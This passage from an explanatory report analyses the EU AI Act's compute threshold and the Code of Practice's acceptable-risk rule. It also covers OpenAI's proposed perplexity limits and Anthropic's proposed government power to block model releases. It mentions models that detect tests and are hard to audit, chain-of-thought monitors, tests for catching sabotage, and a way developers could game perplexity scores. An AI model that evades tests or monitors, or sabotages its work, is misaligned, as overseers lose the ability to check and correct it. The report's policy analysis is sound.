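| Further training on 1.5 trillion tokens of computer code | 0.9 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | 104% |

Suppose the company approves this plan on 1 March and expects to cross the threshold in May. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, because it already knows that the model will cross. If it instead cut the reinforcement learning by 40%, it would finish at 9.96 × 10^24. The model would be almost as capable, but the presumption would not apply. The Commission can still designate such a model. Owners of flooded houses have the same incentive to look for a repair estimate of 49%.

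Once the model is in the category, its developer has four further duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it cause harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
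- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

A company whose model crosses the compute threshold must study the model's risks and mitigate them. It may release the model if it does both, and the same would be true if it had used ten times as much compute.

### Whether compute is a sensible trigger

The usual objection to the threshold is that compute is, as Koessler and colleagues put it, "a very imperfect proxy for risk". It also becomes a worse proxy as algorithms improve. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that better algorithms bring a 2.8-fold gain each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needed 2 × 10^25 operations one year with about 7 × 10^24 the next. The second model would be just as useful to an attacker, but the law's presumption would no longer apply because the model falls below the threshold.

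A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. In July 2025 it covered every model at the frontier, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, explore measures other than compute, and give companies a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

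The main defence of the compute threshold is that a developer can know its compute in advance. Training a large model takes considerable planning. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the recitals explaining the Act's purpose, developers should therefore know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. Capability tests can only be run on a model that already exists, and by then employees may be using it and it could be stolen.

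This is a good argument for using compute as a first filter, because a developer caught by mistake has to do some testing and paperwork, and can object. It would only weakly support a ban on releases above 10^25, because a mistaken ban would do far more harm.

Lawmakers expected the compute threshold to change. Recital 111, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes it as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as technology improves and supplemented with capability benchmarks. By May 2026 the European Commission described the threshold as under review, but it was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July.

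Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the invented model from the category without making it any safer. The Act's definition of systemic risk has the same weakness, because a model can stop being among the most advanced while remaining as dangerous as before. The Commission answers that society may adapt to more capable models. That is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but less so for biological weapons.

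### The code's rule on acceptable risk

Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risk but does not specify how much risk may remain. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to decide this. Its Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework, identify its model's systemic risks, analyse them and determine whether they are acceptable.

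For each risk, the signatory normally defines a series of tiers. These must be measurable and based on what a model can do, but may also be based on how it tends to behave or on estimated risk. The framework must outline the safeguards each tier requires. A model that reaches a tier can therefore still pose an acceptable risk if those safeguards are strong enough.

The code requires at least one tier above the model's current level, so signatories always have to plan for something worse. This could be awkward for OpenAI, a signatory, because its Preparedness Framework has only two levels for cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra has reached the higher one. Unless OpenAI has defined a further tier elsewhere, it has no published level above the model's current one.

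When signatories compare a model with their criteria, they must add a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers might get around. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and testers measure 38%. If better prompting might add 8 percentage points and planned updates another 6, the company should plan for 52% and treat the tier as reached. The code requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no figures. A signatory can't drop the margin, as Anthropic did with its own in 2024, but it can choose a small one and justify it.

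Samwald and colleagues then set a firm condition. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, or can foresee that the risks will soon cease to be acceptable, they must first:

- withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary;
- add safety or security measures;
- identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new determination.

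The rule on acceptable risk combines a duty to halt with duties to mitigate and study. The company must find the risk acceptable before it continues, so doubt counts against going ahead. A signatory would not have followed the code if it asked its staff only whether anyone thought the model was unsafe, as the NRC did about Davis-Besse.

The rule is vaguer about training than about release. It covers development, but the specific steps it lists concern only keeping a model off the market or limiting access to it. A company that found an unacceptable risk halfway through a training run would have to make the risk acceptable "prior to proceeding" and decide for itself which parts of the run it had to stop. OpenAI faced a similar question in August 2026 over the words "further development".

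### Who judges, and who has signed

The signatory judges whether the risks are acceptable, and the code doesn't require it to wait for approval from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But the signatory must send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

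The AI Office could learn from a good report what OpenAI's public posts about Astra left out, such as the refusal rate the model had to reach. The public would learn less, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary.

The code also makes it harder for signatories to change a framework unnoticed. Within five business days of confirming an update, they must give the AI Office an unredacted copy, with a log of what changed and why. They may still weaken the framework, but the AI Office can challenge the change. At least once a year after a release, they must also check whether they have followed the framework and record any lapses.

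The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025). Several signatories are small companies, and the safety chapter matters only to signatories whose models pose systemic risk.

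The code does not bind Meta, but Article 55 does if Meta has a model in the category it covers. A developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The law does not specify whether those means must include a promise not to proceed when risk is unacceptable. The Commission may well use the code as its benchmark anyway. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from developers.

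Under a clause reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Mrs Baker's employer escaped liability by keeping to an official noise code, but an AI developer can't count on the same protection. Only a European standard, once adopted, would create a legal presumption that a developer who met it had complied with the Act.

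### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission says it can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines, which RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, puts at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law.

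These powers leave the European Commission a good deal of discretion. Under *Article 93*, it "may request" measures "where necessary and appropriate". Before it asks for new safeguards, it must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A signatory must show that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds, but if it judges the risk wrongly, the burden of proof shifts to the Commission, which must substantiate its concern before requiring more protection. Unlike the NRC at Davis-Besse, the Commission can gather its evidence without a shutdown, by testing a model that is still on the market.

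The Commission may also open a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic was free to withdraw its 2023 promise to pause, but it could not change a legally binding commitment on its own.

The AI Office had been discussing compliance with developers for a year when it gained its new powers. It called these talks its "first tool of choice", planned to intensify them, and said it might use its powers where the talks were not enough. It said this before 2 August, so the statement shows only how the Commission planned to act. Much of what happens in such talks may stay private because the Act protects the information developers hand over.

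Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the European Commission if they think that developer has broken the rules, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may notice faults that the developer has not reported. The AI Office will need enough experts to judge both the complaints and the developers' reports. In 2025 the leaders of the drafting group backed a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

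### Should a threshold decide, or only inform?

The code bases its tiers on capabilities, and signatories may add risk estimates to them. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm separately, but they may use words such as "moderate" to do so. Koessler and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2024, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code.

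Koessler and colleagues propose that a company decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. Suppose a company decides that its model may cause at most one additional successful attack on a power grid every 1,000 years. It estimates that ten criminal groups a year will try to use the model for such an attack and that 10% of them, or one group a year, will get past its safeguards. The model may then raise that group's chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points. If better safeguards let only 1% of groups through, the limit would be 1 percentage point. The company could set its capability threshold at the level where the model raises a group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and require the better safeguards above it.

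The example also shows why these scholars don't want a risk estimate alone to decide a release. If the true number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the first limit could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percentage point. A company could then justify almost any decision by changing that one assumption. The scholars add that an AI model has many uses, good and bad, and that choosing an acceptable level of risk means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much to spend on protection.

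Their advice that thresholds should "only inform" decisions covers risk thresholds but not capability thresholds, which they regard as a key trigger for safeguards that must be in place before a company goes ahead. They also see advantages in stating a risk limit, because it makes companies act on their estimates and makes it harder to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing how large it is. They would give risk thresholds more weight if estimates became more reliable.

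*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* proposes a stricter model, in which a company states the greatest risk it will accept, uses that to derive measurable limits for both danger and safeguards, and pauses if the safeguards fall short. A company that states no limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't see it or tell when it rises. All twelve frameworks in the study scored below 25% on defining such a limit, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing. The scores assess companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct and involve some subjective judgment, but they do show that most companies had committed themselves to little in advance.

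In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) don't choose between these positions, but sort the field's unsolved problems into three categories: those where scientists disagree, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where companies fail to apply methods that experts already accept. These categories help to separate two complaints about risk thresholds. The first is that some of the numbers needed are unknown, such as how many groups would attack a power grid, and this belongs in the first category. The second is about companies that set their criteria after analysing a risk. Setting them beforehand is standard practice in other industries, so these companies can't blame a lack of scientific knowledge.

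They also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A danger missing from the list adds nothing to the estimate, which is a problem for any threshold, whether it is used to make the decision or only to inform it. The NRC's calculation for Davis-Besse left out corrosion in this way.

Companies should state the level of risk they accept, even if their estimates are too uncertain for a number to decide a release automatically. A company that went ahead despite exceeding its stated limit would at least have to explain why. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, as Britain's HSE does with its guidelines on tolerable risk, but the EU has left the choice to developers. In principle, one signatory could accept ten times as much risk as another and both could follow the code, as long as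 each could justify its criteria to the AI Office.

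## Proposals for binding limits: a shared perplexity ceiling and a government power to block releases

In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would apply to all the leading developers, whereas the EU lets each developer choose its own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree not to pass a certain score for predicting text until they have better ways to monitor their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to let the government block the release of a dangerous model, and in some cases its training. Pachocki has not yet chosen the score, and Anthropic's draft framework describes the unacceptable level of risk only in words.

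### Measuring prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next. Testers use held-out text, which the developer has kept out of the training data. If the model gave the N correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

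and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. These multiply to 1/256, so the log-perplexity is (ln 256)/4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores on 22 November. They come from a fixed sample of the company's own computer code.

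| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

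The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for this measure. With base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99, so a shared limit would have to specify the base.

The effect of a fall in perplexity from 2.69 to 2.14 compounds over a text. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 nats per token gives the correct sequence about ten billion times as much probability as a model with a loss of 0.99.

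OpenAI's scores have also begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. Starting from 0.76, a developer would need almost three years to reach 0.70 at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new rate is based on only nine months of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small.

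### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than people can improve monitoring. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at detecting tests. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to challenge their safety cases, before anyone uses one.

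He goes further in proposing "common limits," each of which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors like those OpenAI used on Astra. He expects new abilities at 0.68 or 0.70 but does not say that the first limit should lie there.

The five questions that applied to the speed limit have these answers so far:

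1. The limit would concern how well a model predicts text, together with "other measurements", as a stand-in for its general capability.
2. A number would mark at least part of the limit, but Pachocki has not proposed one.
3. Developers would have to stop before the limit and wait until they reached the milestone.
4. Pachocki names no grounds for an exception and nobody who could grant one.
5. Nothing would follow from a breach unless developers or governments agreed on a penalty.

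The answer to the third question is stricter than the halt clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applies only once a model is Critical. It is also practical, because developers track a model's loss (its log-perplexity) during training and could stop a run as it approached the limit. By contrast, they can test for many dangerous abilities only after a model has them.

A perplexity limit, unlike the EU's compute threshold, would still apply to a model whose developer used a better algorithm to train it with less computing power. METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around.

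### Weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint reproduces. Developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

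Differences in how developers divide text into tokens make comparison harder still. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Suppose two companies' models predict a 600-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 180, the first model scores 0.80 per token, while the second scores 0.67 and appears to have passed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models 0.20.

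OpenAI staff replied that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that such an adjustment was not hard. Adjusting for tokens is indeed easy, but differences in training data are a bigger problem. A model trained on OpenAI's other code would probably predict OpenAI's held-out code better than an equally capable model from a rival. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI also says companies' scores are not directly comparable.

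The omission of later training matters more, because a perplexity limit would fail to catch the gains from it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. The newer model was far more capable, mostly because OpenAI had improved its later training and taught its models to reason at length. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A limit that also covered "other measurements" could fill this gap, but it would then depend heavily on those measurements rather than on perplexity.

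No one can predict which abilities will appear at which score, so no one can justify a limit by pointing to a known danger just beyond it. A limit can still be useful. The FDA chose its 20 ppb limit for aflatoxin partly because its laboratories could measure that amount, and it was still able to enforce the limit. But developers would find it harder to accept a costly halt at a score with no clear link to harm.

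How far apart the limits should be also depends on the lowest possible score, or floor, which is unknown. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has closed half of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence near the floor, so later limits might have to be closer together.

### Gaming the score and checking it

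A developer near the ceiling would have a reason to make its model look slightly worse, like the owner who looks for a repair estimate just under 50%. Suppose the limit is 0.69 and a model scores 0.685. If the developer made the model move 1% of its probability at every step to nonsense tokens, the score would rise by about 0.01, to 0.695. The model would then be permitted, though almost as capable as before.

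Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection in reply to Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim answered that perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, though he agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset. Assessors with access to the model would probably notice anything as crude as the nonsense tokens, but they would have more trouble catching a developer that left certain kinds of code out of its training data and gave an innocent reason.

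An outside body could make cheating harder by keeping its own secret test data and running every developer's model on it. It would need access to versions of the models from before later training, which companies seldom share. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that for now the published scores come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that no comparable figures are available from other laboratories.

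The milestone needs a definition and an independent judge too. The proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). If the milestone were "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", a company could claim to have reached it with a new monitor that worked badly. A requirement to catch, say, 95% of sabotage attempts designed by outside testers would be much firmer. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a demanding milestone could halt development for years, and companies would press for an easier one.

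### Altman and Brockman on judgment

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out two principles for shared standards in a company post. The first would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a well-aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. These limits could move as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

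They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. They do not explain how a perplexity score would measure the gap between a model and a person.

Altman and Brockman also write that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Their proposal is therefore a hybrid standard that combines a numerical threshold with a judgment about whether the safeguards suffice. Some judgment is hard to avoid when a technology changes this fast. But they do not say who would exercise it, how anyone would enforce the limits, or what part governments would play. If each company interpreted the standards for itself, the ceiling would bind it little more than its own framework does.

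### The power to block in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Amodei had already proposed in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the government regulate AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. A framework Anthropic (2026) published that month describes several ways to do this.

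The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

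Under one option, a government agency could act if it identified any of these violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards.

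The agency could then seek fines for releasing a model with inadequate protection, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use. It could also seek civil penalties from developers that failed to test, publish a safety framework or report incidents. These penalties would increase with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue, but Anthropic suggests no amounts.

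Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency's power. The agency might have to sue for each remedy, with fast-tracked cases or temporary orders when a catastrophe was imminent. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its remedies through an expedited court review. Most important, it could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk.

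This last limit makes the evaluator very powerful. The agency could not block a model that its own scientists thought was dangerous if the developer and a qualified evaluator disagreed. The NRC had more freedom at Davis-Besse, since it could have ordered a shutdown without proof of a leak. But poor inspection records helped FirstEnergy there, whereas under Anthropic's list, missing reports or an evaluation without enough access would themselves be grounds for action.

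A developer might also look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The meaning of "significant" would still be open to dispute, as it was in the benzene case, and Anthropic gives no probability at which a risk becomes significant.

The comparison with the FAA is also inexact. The FAA must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but the framework does not require a developer to obtain approval before each release. The evaluator reviews a report that may appear only every six months, so a model could be in use before any outsider found it dangerous. The proposed power is closer to an airworthiness directive, which the FAA issues for aircraft already in service.

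Developers that followed the rules could still be liable for harm. Anthropic says compliance should not create immunity or even a presumption against liability.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and safety. It extends the June proposals to what happens inside companies. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.

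Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without its safeguards improving to match. This resembles OpenAI's second principle, but a public authority could enforce it. Legislators would still have to define the limits and decide what counts as a matching improvement.

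The speed limit is easier to check. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Inspectors would mostly need to know when training ended and when researchers began to use the model, though a developer could still dispute which models the rule covered. Anthropic now applies a 14-day wait to its own most advanced models, with an exemption for safety research. It has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January.

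### Objections from both sides

Opponents argue that such rules would help competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November while Anthropic was slowing down. President Trump has argued that strict regulation could let China catch up. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if all research stopped during it. The real loss would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models.

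A law would at least solve the problem of competition between American companies, which Anthropic cited when it withdrew its own pledge to pause. For China, Amodei proposes blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. His plan therefore depends on export controls preserving the American lead even though the waiting periods would reduce it.

Another objection is that large companies would write rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow would shut out newcomers. The June thresholds partly address this concern by exempting companies with modest revenue and research budgets. But a newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic would soon exceed those thresholds and face rules that its larger rivals had helped to design.

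Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, makes the related charge that the outside evaluators would come from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The June framework would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest, and it suggests paying them from a common fund. These rules would address direct payments better than shared views or old friendships. Anthropic also supports public funding and government evaluators, which would reduce its influence more.

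Le Pogam also calls the regulator a single point of failure, and complains that Amodei gave no thought to controlling the officials who could shut a model down. This is unfair to the June framework, which includes court review and a closed list of violations. The criticism is stronger against the November essay, which would extend the government's power to training. Hot Air reports that the power would be subject to "a defined administrative process", but how well this controlled officials would depend largely on whether it kept the June limits.

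Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on finished models leaves companies free to keep discovering better training methods. They could use these all at once when the limit lifted, or a rival could steal them. He would rather limit computing power or delay deployment. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar wants to outlaw AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", but regulators would also need a way to tell when a model had reached that point.

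Neither company's proposal had become binding by the start of December. When Pachocki published his post, The Vanguard USA noted that no other developer had agreed to his limit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders support action on AI, will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Overriding a Trump veto would require a two-thirds vote in each house.
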